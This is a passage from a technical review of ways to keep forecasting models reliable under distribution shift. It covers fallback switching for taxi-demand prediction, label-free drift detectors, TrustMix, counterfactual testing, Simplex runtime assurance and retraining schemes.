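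A test of EIA could use outside records, such as travel bans, snowfall and public holidays, to date the shifts. The researcher should fix these dates before looking at any forecast errors. If "shift" meant hours in which the complex model did badly, the simple model would look good by definition. Hofmann's list of the 22 days on which EIA used the simple model most has a similar problem, because it can show what happened after EIA switched but not which storms EIA missed.

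Outside records do not cover every cause, so some apparent false switches may be correct reactions to unrecorded events. Adding artificial shifts to real data avoids this problem. For example, one could take several quiet months of taxi counts, remove 60% of the trips for six hours at random times, and recalculate both models' forecasts from the altered counts. This would give exact switching delays with realistic noise and daily patterns. It would not show how often such shifts occur or whether real storms affect the counts in the same way, so estimating the overall benefit would still require the unaltered data.

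### Choosing settings without future data

Trying many settings for a switching rule on the test data and reporting the best result would exaggerate its accuracy, even though the rule has few settings. *AIBL* (2026) avoids this on the electricity data by using the first 5,000 observations to set up the method, the next 5,000 to determine its parameters and the remaining 35,312 for the results. Because the data set has no marked drift points, the paper reports no recovery times.

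For the taxi data, a researcher could train the complex model on 2009–2011, choose the averaging window, any switching margin and the detector thresholds on 2012–2013, and test every method on data from 2014 onward. All methods should be tuned on the same period and for the same objective, including the penalty for switching. The tuning could also be repeated every year, as long as it uses only earlier data.

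The main difficulty is that storms are rare. Two years contain more than 17,000 hours but perhaps only two or three severe storms, so the setting that scores best may suit only one of them. Simulated shifts can help rule out settings that work only for one length of storm. The final results should list the gain for each storm, because the number of storms limits the strength of the evidence, even when a Diebold-Mariano test on thousands of hours gives a tiny p-value.

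### ControlledShifts

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a set of three benchmarks for self-driving cars, shows why a test needs more than one reference point. It tests models that predict where vehicles will move next, using about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and creates shifts by withholding unusual scenes from training. The first benchmark withholds the scenes with the most irrelevant road users and removes those road users in the test. The second withholds the most safety-critical scenes, and the third withholds certain road layouts, mostly long, straight corridors.

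Each model receives two scores. "Quality" compares its errors with those of a naive model, which sees only the car's own past movement and no map or other traffic. "Stability" compares its errors with its own errors after training and testing on an ordinary random split. Both scores use the ratio $\rho$ of the reference error to the model's error. For each of five error measures $m$ in the set $M$, Navarro and colleagues combine the ratios on familiar and withheld scenes and then average:

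$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\sqrt{\rho_{m,\text{seen}}\;\rho_{m,\text{unseen}}}.$$

A value above 1 is better than the reference. The averages over the three shifts are as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 27.2 million | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 1.76 | 0.97 |
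| Naive model | 0.6 million | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The stability and accuracy rankings are nearly opposite. The naive model is the most stable but the least accurate. On the withheld scenes, its error in predicting the final position was 1.7 to 4.8 times that of the other models. A poor model can be stable because it has little accuracy to lose, so stability alone is not a good reason to use a model as a fallback.

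The naive model's first place in stability also depends on one benchmark, the withheld road layouts. It scores 1.19 there, perhaps because a car's past movement is a good guide on a straight road. It scores 0.95 on each of the other two shifts, and would rank fourth of five without the road layouts.

The choice of error measure also matters. A rule that compared position errors would never switch to the naive model here. But on all three sets of withheld scenes, the naive model's predicted paths came too close to another road user less often than those of the three largest models. A rule that compared how often this happened would switch from those models to the naive one, but not from AutoBot, whose paths came too close even less often.

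Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference model is an open problem. They used a small neural network rather than a constant-speed forecast, which is easier to interpret but which they thought too inaccurate for a useful comparison. The choice is easier for a switching system, because the fallback model is the natural reference. ControlledShifts also trained each model only once per benchmark, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Its scenes are separate and not in time order, so it can show how accurate each model is under a shift but not how quickly a system would switch between them.

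## Falling back when true outcomes arrive late or never

The taxi system receives each hour's true count in time for the next forecast, but many predictors receive true outcomes much later. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, a subscription service can count a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a lender finds out about a default months after granting the loan. Until then, nobody can calculate the errors that EIA compares, so a system needs another basis for deciding when to fall back.

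### How delay affects the error comparison

Suppose the latest known error is always from $k$ hours before the hour being forecast ($k=1$ for the taxis). To separate the effect of the delay from that of averaging, suppose also that the rule uses whichever model had the smaller latest known error. The fallback in this example doesn't copy recent counts, and its error is always 110 trips. As in the earlier worked example, the complex model's error is 50 trips in normal hours and 400 during a shift. Using the fallback therefore reduces the error by $a=290$ trips in each hour of a shift and increases it by $b=60$ trips in each normal hour.

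If the shift lasts from hour 1 to hour $m$, the rule uses the fallback from hour $k+1$ to hour $m+k$. For $k<m$, the total saving is

$$a(m-k)-bk,$$

which is positive only if $m>k(1+b/a)$. If $k\geq m$, the system misses the shift entirely and then uses the fallback for $m$ normal hours. For an eight-hour shift, the results are as follows.

| Delay $k$ | Hours in which the rule uses the fallback | Total error saved |
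|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2–9 | 1,970 |
| 4 hours | 5–12 | 920 |
| 7 hours | 8–15 | −130 |
| 24 hours | 25–32 | −480 |

Averaging the errors over several hours would add to these delays, and a last-value fallback would itself be out of date.

Leest and colleagues study a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will leave. It scores each subscription seven days before expiry, and the service waits until 30 days after expiry to see whether the customer renews. The outcome is therefore known 37 days after the prediction, so with the same $a$ and $b$, a shift would have to last about 45 days before the error comparison helped. If outcomes never arrive, the comparison can't start.

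### Rejecting unusual inputs

Baier developed a method for a case in which true outcomes never arrive. A car-parts supplier needed to know how much liquid flows through an engine component, but a flow sensor would have been difficult and expensive to install, so a model estimates the flow from a pump's speed and 20 readings of a pressure curve. Engineers can measure the true flow only on a test bench.

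The system first checks whether the 21 inputs resemble the training data, and the model makes a new prediction only if they do. Otherwise, the system keeps its previous prediction, because other parts of the engine act on it and a wrong adjustment could do more harm than a skipped one. A long run of rejected inputs triggers an alert.

One of the checks that Baier considered uses the Mahalanobis distance. In its squared form, this is

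$$D(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and which inputs vary together. If pressure normally rises with pump speed, high pressure at low speed gives a large distance even though each value is common on its own.

Baier set the limit so that 95% of the training data passed, which means the system also rejects about 5% of ordinary readings. The check stores only about 400 numbers. A nearest-neighbour check stores the whole training set, about 200,000 numbers, which is too many for the small computer in the vehicle.

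For the second step, Baier compared prediction models on 13,354 readings from the test bench. Support vector regression had an average error of 3.54%, a small neural network 4.51% and polynomial regression 5.70%. To measure robustness, Baier split the readings at random into ten batches and compared the errors across them. Random batches all come from the same mix of conditions, so this comparison shows how much the error varies by chance but gives little information about drift. Baier reports that the full method was significantly more accurate than ordinary prediction models.

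This fallback is weaker than the last-value forecast because it repeats the model's last accepted estimate rather than the last true value. If the flow rises from 20 to 30 mm³ and the system rejects all later inputs, the estimate stays at 20. The method suits a brief sensor fault better than a lasting change.

### Moving gradually towards a fallback

A fixed limit treats two nearly identical inputs very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, avoid this by mixing two predicted distributions:

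$$p(y\mid x)=T(x)\,p_f(y\mid x)+(1-T(x))\,p_0(y\mid x).$$

Here $p_f$ comes from the main model, $p_0$ is a fallback that the user chooses, and $T(x)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the Mahalanobis distance $D(x)$, which TrustMix calculates from the main network's internal features instead of the raw inputs:

$$T(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{g(D(x))}}.$$

The function $g$ is a small neural network whose output cannot decrease as the distance grows, so the main model's weight never increases with distance and eventually approaches zero.

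For example, the main model might predict 400 trips with a standard deviation of 20, while the fallback has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150. With $T=0.6$, the mixture has a mean of 340. Its variance is

$$0.6\cdot20^2+0.4\cdot150^2+0.6\cdot0.4\cdot(400-250)^2=14{,}640,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 121 trips. The last term is there because the two models disagree about the mean.

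TrustMix leaves the main model unchanged and fits the weight on held-out labelled examples from normal conditions. It needs no examples of a shift, because some normal inputs are more unusual than others. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual of these examples, results under a shift typically worsened much more than when they removed the same number at random.

The performance measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gave the true outcome a high probability and very high when it was confident and wrong. The table shows median scores for numerical predictions under a shift.

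| Test | Main model | Best other method | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather at new places and times | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Ship's engine power in unusual operation | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Corrupted face photographs | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Yelp review scores, after training on Amazon reviews | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

A model can improve this score just by assigning more uncertainty to its forecasts, even if its central forecast gets no better. A taxi dispatcher who uses only the central forecast could therefore gain much less than the table suggests.

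Distance also predicted the main model's poor performance better on some datasets than on others. Its rank correlation with the main model's score was 0.49 for the face photographs, but only 0.09 for the Yelp reviews and 0.08 for the ship's engine. The fallback was much better than the main model on the most distant face photographs, but it was not better at any distance on corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. With one of the ImageNet networks, TrustMix scored 3.28, slightly worse than the unmodified network's 3.25.

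If the user has no better fallback, TrustMix uses a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the main model's predictions on the training data. In an artificial test, this default scored 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the correct fallback and 11.29 for the main model alone. It would be a poor choice for forecasting taxi demand during a blizzard, because it would pull forecasts towards the average when true demand was close to zero. Ziomek and colleagues name the choice of fallback as the method's main limitation.

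### Uncertainty and disagreement

Two further methods use signs of uncertainty in the model's own predictions. In uncertainty drift detection (UDD), Baier runs each input through the network many times, switching off a different random set of hidden units each time. For numerical predictions, Baier measures uncertainty by the variance of the results. Five predictions of 396, 398, 400, 402 and 404 trips have a variance of 8, while predictions of 180, 250, 300, 350 and 420 have a variance of 6,760.

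UDD feeds this variance to ADWIN, the drift detector described earlier, in place of the forecast error. After an alarm, the user obtains true outcomes for the most recent examples and retrains the network. The method therefore suits cases where outcomes are expensive to obtain, but it still needs some of them.

Baier tested UDD on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Without retraining, the RMSE was 171.47. Five retrainings at equal intervals reduced it to 144.94, and five at the times UDD chose reduced it to 129.93. ADWIN, which had access to every true outcome, reached 127.07 with eight retrainings, so UDD came close with far fewer outcomes. On air-quality data, the RMSE was 1.170 without retraining and only slightly better with UDD, at 1.151. Retraining after ADWIN's alarms raised it to 1.387.

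On two artificial streams, UDD found every drift that affected the outcome and raised no false alarms, but detection took an average of 133 observations on one stream and 247 on the other. With hourly data, that would be about five and a half days and ten days. Baier created these drifts by changing the distribution of the inputs, so the test doesn't cover cases where only the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Baier says UDD cannot detect such changes, but assumes they are rare in practice.

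Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models instead. Their method, D3M, works for classifiers and has three stages:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network produces a distribution over possible outputs. The average gives the main prediction, and random draws act as alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a batch of normal inputs, measures how often each alternative differs from the main prediction, and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows which rates are normal.
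3. **Deploy.** D3M calculates the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it is above, say, 90% of the normal values.

For example, three alternative models might give different diagnoses from the main model for 2, 3 and 5 of 20 patients. The highest rate of disagreement is 25%, which triggers an alarm if 90% of normal batches stay below 20%. This calculation doesn't use the true diagnoses.

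Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three data sets with shifts known to make classifiers less accurate. The table compares its detection rates with those of Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and has to adjust a network during monitoring.

| Data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease at other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% |
| New photographs of familiar objects | 10 | 40% | 37% |
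| | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% |

D3M's results varied a lot between runs. For heart disease with batches of 50, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points. With batches of 20, D3M detected the shift only 25% of the time, less often than with batches of 10.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M in a setting closer to real use, with a model that predicted from hospital records which patients would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to later ones, its performance hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change.

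The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for any input stays the same. If so, and if the correct rule is one of the alternatives considered, then after a harmful shift at least one accurate alternative disagrees with the main model more often than before. But D3M tracks only the maximum disagreement, which may not rise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, the detection rate is low whenever the false-alarm rate is low, however large the sample.

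The reverse argument, from disagreement to harm, is weaker. If the two input distributions differ by at most $\kappa$ (the largest change in the probability of any event), the proof requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error on the old data. But disagreement is an event, so its probability can rise by at most $\kappa$, and no real shift can meet the condition. This weakness is unsurprising, because when two models disagree on new data, the alternative may be the one that is wrong.

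### Testing the model on a reproduced shift

Leest and colleagues estimate the effect of a shift by recreating it in older data with known outcomes. They point out that the same change in the inputs can have two different causes. If a streaming service's data show less listening, customers may be losing interest and about to leave. Or they may be listening as much as before, but the software failed to match them with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros.

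Older estimation methods each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones, which is appropriate if the customers have changed. Optimal transport, as used here, pairs new inputs with old outcomes, which is appropriate if only the records have changed. The next table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, a measure of classification performance that ranges from 0 to 1.

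| Cause | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Counterfactual model testing reproduces both causes. It uses the data system's records, such as whether each match succeeded or how old a stored table was, to identify faults and recreate them in the old data. It then reweights the old customers to resemble the current ones, using only variables that the faults didn't affect. Finally, it runs the model on the altered data and compares the predictions with the known outcomes.

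Suppose a model is right for 90% of active customers and 70% of inactive ones, and each group makes up half of the old data. Its accuracy is 80%. If 80% of current customers are inactive, reweighting the old data gives an estimated accuracy of 74%. If recreating a fault lowers accuracy to 50% for active customers and 60% for inactive ones, the estimate falls to 58%. Repairing the fault would therefore raise estimated accuracy by 16 percentage points.

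Leest and colleagues tested the method on real data with simulated faults. For the streaming service with missing data, its F1 estimate was off by an average of 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 11.2 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change was slightly better, at 2.9 points against 3.4. In the main experiments, they assumed that someone had already identified every fault, which would be hard in a real system.

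Leest and colleagues also followed the streaming model over 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, matching failed for many customers, but repairing it would have improved the model very little, so this large change in the data had reduced accuracy only slightly. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, and the researchers could not establish why.

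### Unusual inputs and changed relations

A network can predict well even when its inputs are unusual. Suppose a trade fair brings 900 trips an hour to a zone that never had more than 700 in the training data. The network predicts 880 trips for the next hour and the true count is 890, so it misses by 10. If the distance from the training data reduces the network's weight to 0.5 and the fallback's mean is 400, TrustMix predicts 640 and misses by 250. The two-step method would reject the inputs and might repeat an earlier prediction of 690, which misses by 200.

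The opposite case, in which the inputs look normal but the prediction is wrong, is more dangerous. For example, the network might predict 400 trips for a Monday afternoon, but the city then closes the roads without warning and only 40 take place. The distance, the variance between runs and the disagreement between models are the same as on any other Monday, because none of them depends on the outcome. If trip counts arrive a day late, the inputs can look normal for the whole day.

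If only $p(y\mid x)$ changes, a detector that uses only inputs and predictions raises alarms exactly as often as it did before, however much data it receives. Counterfactual testing cannot detect the change either, because it scores the model against outcomes from the old relation between $x$ and $y$.

### Evidence that the fallback is better

As with the drift detectors, an alarm about the main model does not show that the fallback is better. With the errors from the delay example, the fallback saves 290 trips if the main model has failed and costs 60 if it hasn't. Switching therefore pays only if the probability of failure is above

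$$\frac{60}{290+60}\approx17\%.$$

An alarm may not raise the probability that far. Suppose that shifts affect 1% of hours, about the share in which EIA used the simple model. If a detector raised an alarm in 74% of shift hours and 10% of normal hours, only 7% of its alarms would be correct, so switching at every alarm would increase the total error. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, 43% of alarms would be correct and switching would reduce the total error.

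This calculation needs an estimate of both models' errors under the same conditions, which late outcomes can provide. A company can store both forecasts for every case and, once the outcomes are known, compare the models' errors at each level of distance or disagreement. If the fallback was more accurate above a certain level in several separate shifts, that level is a reasonable point to switch. The switching point could differ for each pair of models, as the contrast between the face photographs and ImageNet suggests.

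For a new kind of shift, the company could run both models on the same reproduced data. Leest and colleagues mention switching to a fallback as one use of their estimates, but their experiments estimate the value of repairs. In the streaming example with missing data, their estimate of the gain from a repair was off by 1.6 points, while their estimate of the F1 score itself was off by 6.8. Errors that affect both sides of a comparison partly cancel, which might also help when comparing two models. But the true gains were also small, which made a small error easier to achieve.

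The most direct evidence is a small random sample of current cases whose outcomes the company obtains quickly, for example by paying staff to investigate them. If the fallback's error is 40 trips smaller on average and the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 150, the company needs about

$$\left(\frac{1.96\cdot150}{40}\right)^2\approx54$$

independent cases for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The sample has to be random, because a bank that checks only payments its customers complain about would learn little about the frauds they haven't noticed. The sample also shows whether both models are too inaccurate to use, in which case deactivating the system may be better than switching.

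## Fixed models that can be tested against models that keep learning

A switching system with two fixed models is an alternative to a single model that keeps learning. Baier and colleagues chose fixed models partly for practical reasons. They note that a company builds a static model once and can test it extensively before using it, and that companies often hesitate to deploy models that change automatically because they fear bugs and unexpected behaviour.

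### Reproducibility and computing power

If a dispatcher asks why the system forecast 400 trips for a certain hour last March, an engineer can enter the same inputs into a static network and get 400 again. If the network updates itself every hour, the engineer first has to restore the parameters it had at that moment, either from a stored copy or by replaying every update in order, which is possible only if someone arranged in advance to keep the necessary records.

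Static models also use less computing power, although the difference is small for the taxi network. With the 59 inputs estimated earlier, one forecast takes 7,680 multiplications. A training step takes roughly three times as many, so one pass through three years of training data takes as many as nine years of forecasts. That is about 12 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can finish in seconds. The difference matters more for much larger models or very small computers, such as the wireless sensors that Baier and colleagues mention.

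### What an engineer can verify

Some properties of the taxi system follow from its formulas, and an engineer can prove them before release. Others depend on how demand behaves.

| Component | Provable in advance | Testable on past data | Unknown in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value forecast | Each forecast equals the latest reported count | How much demand usually changes in an hour | The next change in demand |
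| Neural network | Limits on how far a given change in the inputs can move the forecast | Accuracy in past storms and on past holidays | Accuracy in conditions it has never met |
| Selector | It always issues one of the two forecasts, and it switches within a known time if the errors stay within known limits | Savings, delays and false switches | Whether the recently better model will be better in the next hour |

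The limits for the network come from its structure. It has one hidden layer of 128 units, so with a single output its forecast is

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{128}v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+c_j),$$

where training sets the weights $v_j$ and $w_j$ and the constants $b$ and $c_j$. Each unit's output changes by at most as much as the sum inside it. If input $k$ changes by $\delta$, the forecast therefore changes by at most

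$$|\delta|\sum_{j=1}^{128}|v_j\,w_{jk}|.$$

If this sum is 0.8 for the latest count, a counting mistake of 100 trips can change the forecast by at most 80. Anyone with the weights can calculate this limit, but it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

For the selector, an engineer can prove a maximum delay. Suppose the average error of the model in use is lower by at most $G$ trips, and the other model then does better by at least $a$ trips in every hour. With a smoothing factor of $\lambda$, the selector switches after $k$ hours at the latest, where $k$ is the smallest whole number for which

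$$k>\frac{\ln(1+G/a)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\lambda)\big)}.$$

With the assumed factor of 2/7 and the errors from the worked example, the selector switches to the simple model after one hour in which that model's error is 290 trips lower. It switches back after at most six hours in which the complex model's error is 60 trips lower. In the example it switched back after four hours, because the complex model's error was 400 trips lower in the first.

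### Testing the models together

Testing the two models separately doesn't show how well the selector switches between them. Suppose the complex model's error alternates between 50 and 110 trips from hour to hour, and the simple model's error is 110 when the complex model's is 50, and 50 when it is 110. Each model alone has an average error of 80. Once this pattern has settled, the model that did better in the latest hour always has the lower smoothed error, whatever the smoothing factor, so the selector always chooses the model that is about to do worse and misses by 110 trips every hour.

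Taxi demand is unlikely to follow such a regular pattern, but a fault in the data feed could realistically cause the same problem. Suppose true demand stays at 400 trips and the feed starts reporting zero. The last-value forecast repeats the first false zero, so its measured error is zero when the second arrives. If the network keeps predicting about 400, its measured error is about 400. The selector then switches to the simple model and forecasts zero trips, although true demand hasn't changed.

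The selector can't recognise this fault because it uses the same counts as both models. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a related problem in control systems, where ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that affect several components at once. The system can't simply reject zero counts, because a blizzard can produce real ones, as it did in January 2015. It needs separate evidence that the feed works, such as the number of cabs that have sent a signal in the past hour.

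The selector's memory needs testing too. If the computer restarts during a storm and resets the two averages to their normal values of 50 and 110, the system uses the complex model for one more hour, which adds 290 trips to its error.

Baier and colleagues retrained the taxi study's "static" complex model every year, so the test from 2012 to 2018 used seven different networks. Engineers at a real company would have had to test each one, both alone and with the selector. When a new network replaces an old one, the stored average error still comes from the old network. The company can correct this by running the new network on the last few days of data and starting the average from those errors.

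### Simplex and its proof of safety

Control engineers can use a complex component that nobody can fully verify by pairing it with a simple one that they have verified. This well-established approach is called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting program.

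Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster one. A small verified program lets the fast one reorder the items but not add, delete or change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

It may be impossible to check whether a command to a moving machine is correct, so Simplex allows any command after which the simple controller could still keep the machine safe. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal controller was new and complex. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

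Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting from it, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. Their selector hands control to the simple controller if the system could leave the recoverable states within one time step. It returns control to the complex controller only when the safety margin is large enough for several steps.

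A car driving towards a wall shows how this works. Let its distance from the wall be $x$ and its speed $v$. If the brakes can reduce the speed by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so its safety margin is

$$h=x-\frac{v^2}{10}.$$

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the complex controller accelerates the car by 3 metres per second every second, the margin shrinks at a rate of $1.6v$, or 3.2 metres in a tenth of a second. The selector therefore starts braking when the margin falls below 3.2 metres.

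Full braking keeps the margin constant, while the lower speed reduces the margin the car needs. If the selector returned control as soon as one step was safe, it would do so after a tenth of a second and might have to brake again immediately. Requiring a margin for five steps makes it wait until the speed is below about 4 metres per second. This requirement has the same purpose as the earlier one-way margin for the error comparison.

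Even this small selector is easy to get slightly wrong. If the engineer calculates the 3.2 metres from the speed at the start of the step, as the formula of Mehmood and colleagues suggests, the result is too low. The car speeds up during the step, so the true loss is 3.224 metres. With a margin of 3.21 metres, the selector would let the car accelerate, and full braking would start 1.4 centimetres too late. A limit that covers the whole step removes the problem.

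*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in designing a Simplex system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the simple controller and the selector must also run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can invalidate the proof's guarantee.

### Why a forecast fallback offers less

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback in Simplex only has to maintain or restore safety. It doesn't have to perform as well as the complex controller. The last-value forecast offers no comparable guarantee. An engineer can understand it in a minute, but its error has no limit, and in the first hour of a storm it is no more accurate than the network.

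Simplex also acts before the complex controller can cause harm, because it uses a model of the machine to predict what could happen next, whereas the error comparison acts only after the complex model has made large errors. The sorting program can check a list before using it, but the selector can't check a forecast this way because the true count doesn't exist yet.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe, so engineers can use a neural network as the fallback. In one case study, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The method requires a way to recognise an unsafe command before carrying it out, which a demand forecaster doesn't have.

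Simplex can also fail when conditions change, because its proof depends on assumptions about the machine. If ice reduces the car's braking from 5 to 2 metres per second every second, the stopping distance at 20 metres per second rises from 40 to 100 metres, and the selector would brake much too late.

A company can get closer to Simplex by putting the guarantee on the decision instead of the forecast. For example, it could keep at least 30 cabs near a hospital whatever the system predicts. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes the same idea in a laboratory where small computer-controlled cars had been colliding. The camera system now reports the uncertainty in each car's position, and the cars stop if it is too high. Stopping is safe in that laboratory even if every position estimate is wrong.

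### Lasting change and the switching scheme

A fixed pair of models predicts poorly after a lasting change. If demand settles into a new daily pattern, the complex model keeps predicting the old one, and the last-value forecast never learns any pattern. With the errors from the worked example, the fallback misses by 110 trips an hour. A network that had learned the new pattern might miss by 50 again, which would reduce the total error by 10,080 trips per zone in a week.

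Baier, Kühl and Satzger, in *How to Cope with Change?*, distinguish two ways to let a model learn from new data. Retraining discards the old model and trains another from scratch, while incremental updating modifies the existing one. An updated model still benefits from older data, but retraining avoids carrying over outdated patterns from the old model.

*Switching Scheme* handles slow drift by combining model updates with full retraining. When a drift detector raises an alarm, the system updates its model if the last full training was less than a year ago and otherwise trains a new one, in both cases using the latest two years of data. Despite its name, the scheme doesn't switch to a simpler model. Baier and colleagues tested it on taxi demand from 2011 to June 2018, with XGBoost as the model.

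| Strategy | sMAPE | RMSE | Updates | Full retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change after first training | 11.354% | 57.568 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining every year | 11.037% | 56.083 | 0 | 7 |
| Retraining at ADWIN alarms | 11.036% | 56.013 | 0 | 36 |
| Updating every quarter | 10.913% | 54.430 | 30 | 0 |
| Updating at ADWIN alarms | 10.946% | 54.447 | 28 | 0 |
| Switching scheme with ADWIN | 10.726% | 54.582 | 27 | 6 |

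These sMAPE values are about twice as high as they would be in the EIA test, probably because this version divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true count instead of their sum.

Every strategy improved on the unchanged model, but retraining 36 times at ADWIN's alarms was hardly more accurate than retraining yearly, seven times in all. With each of the four detectors in the study, the switching scheme had the lowest sMAPE, but plain updating had a lower RMSE than switching.

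Baier and colleagues rely mainly on sMAPE because demand fell. The fall makes RMSE a poor way to compare different years, but RMSE can still compare two methods over the same years. The two measures probably disagree because RMSE gives more weight to the early years, when demand was high and updating worked well. After 2014, the quarterly updates became considerably less accurate on sMAPE, and by the end even quarterly retraining was more accurate, so the model apparently had to be retrained from scratch from time to time.

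Baier and colleagues repeated the test on about 5.7 million flights from Chicago's O'Hare airport between 1990 and 2008, this time to predict whether a flight would be delayed. The unchanged model was right 72.1% of the time. With ADWIN, updating raised this to 74.3%, the switching scheme to 74.9% and plain retraining to 75.0%. Some adaptation clearly helped on both data sets, but the best kind differed.

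### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

The lockdowns of 2020 were hard for a fixed pair of models to handle because they were both sudden and long. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) studied one of them in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. Their static model, fitted to past data, added up separate effects of the calendar and the weather. It performed poorly once businesses closed and people stayed at home.

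The adaptive versions kept these learned effects but continually adjusted their weights to recent demand. They reduced forecast errors significantly. The researchers also used data from Italy, where the lockdown had started earlier, to anticipate the change in France. Combining several forecasts improved the results further.

Adjusting a model's weights preserves the daily pattern, which is lost when the forecast just copies the latest value. In the earlier example of a storm that cut demand to a tenth of normal, the last-value forecast was 40 trips and the true count was 25. A model that has learned to multiply its normal forecast by 0.1 gets that hour exactly right. However, it has to estimate the multiplier from noisy hourly data, and it may have only a few hours of that data in a storm, compared with weeks in a lockdown.

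### Recent evidence on maintenance

Two dissertations from 2026 report mixed results for automatic maintenance. Trat combined several drift detectors with several prediction models and tested the method on two industrial tasks, predicting how long production steps take at a forging company and predicting furniture delivery times. The method reduced errors by up to 43.85% on the first task and 60.82% on the second. These are the largest improvements over any baseline, so the gain over the strongest baseline may be much smaller.

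In *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift*, Poenaru-Olaru (2026) studied models that help run large computer systems by predicting failures, detecting anomalies and forecasting capacity needs. Whether drift alarms were a good guide to retraining depended on the data. For anomaly detection and forecasting, retraining after alarms was sometimes less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule. The wrong detector could also lead to too few updates or unnecessary ones.

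The taxi results support the same conclusion. A company can therefore start with a regular schedule, which is easier to plan and review, and add alarms only if they improve accuracy on its own past data.

### The risks of updating

A model that learns from new data also learns from errors in it. For example, if demand is steady at 400 trips an hour and a faulty feed reports zero for five hours, exponential smoothing that gives each new count a weight of 0.2 lowers its forecast to 131. After the feed recovers, the forecast takes nine hours to come back within 40 trips of the true level, while the last-value forecast recovers after one correct count. Updating a neural network on false counts can do longer-lasting damage, since they may change thousands of weights and it is hard to tell which ones.

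Learning from recent data can also mean losing older knowledge. If severe blizzards occur at random, once every three years on average, about half of all two-year training windows contain none, and a model retrained only on such a window has no examples of them to learn from. Incremental updates preserve some of what the model learned earlier, but may not preserve what matters in a blizzard.

A model's own predictions may affect the data it later learns from. Baier, Kühl and Satzger give the example of a system that predicts which neighbourhoods have the most crime. The police send more officers there, crime falls, and the system's old prediction is no longer correct. Recorded crime can instead rise if the extra patrols record more minor offences. A model that keeps learning from those records might then lead police to send even more patrols.

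Finally, a company can't review a model that changes constantly. Hourly updates create 8,760 versions a year. The switching scheme made only 33 changes in seven and a half years, or about one every 12 weeks, which leaves time to test each new version before using it. The new version can run in the background while the old one makes the predictions, as in the rendezvous architecture. If the old model has already become unreliable, the company can use the last-value forecast until the review is finished.

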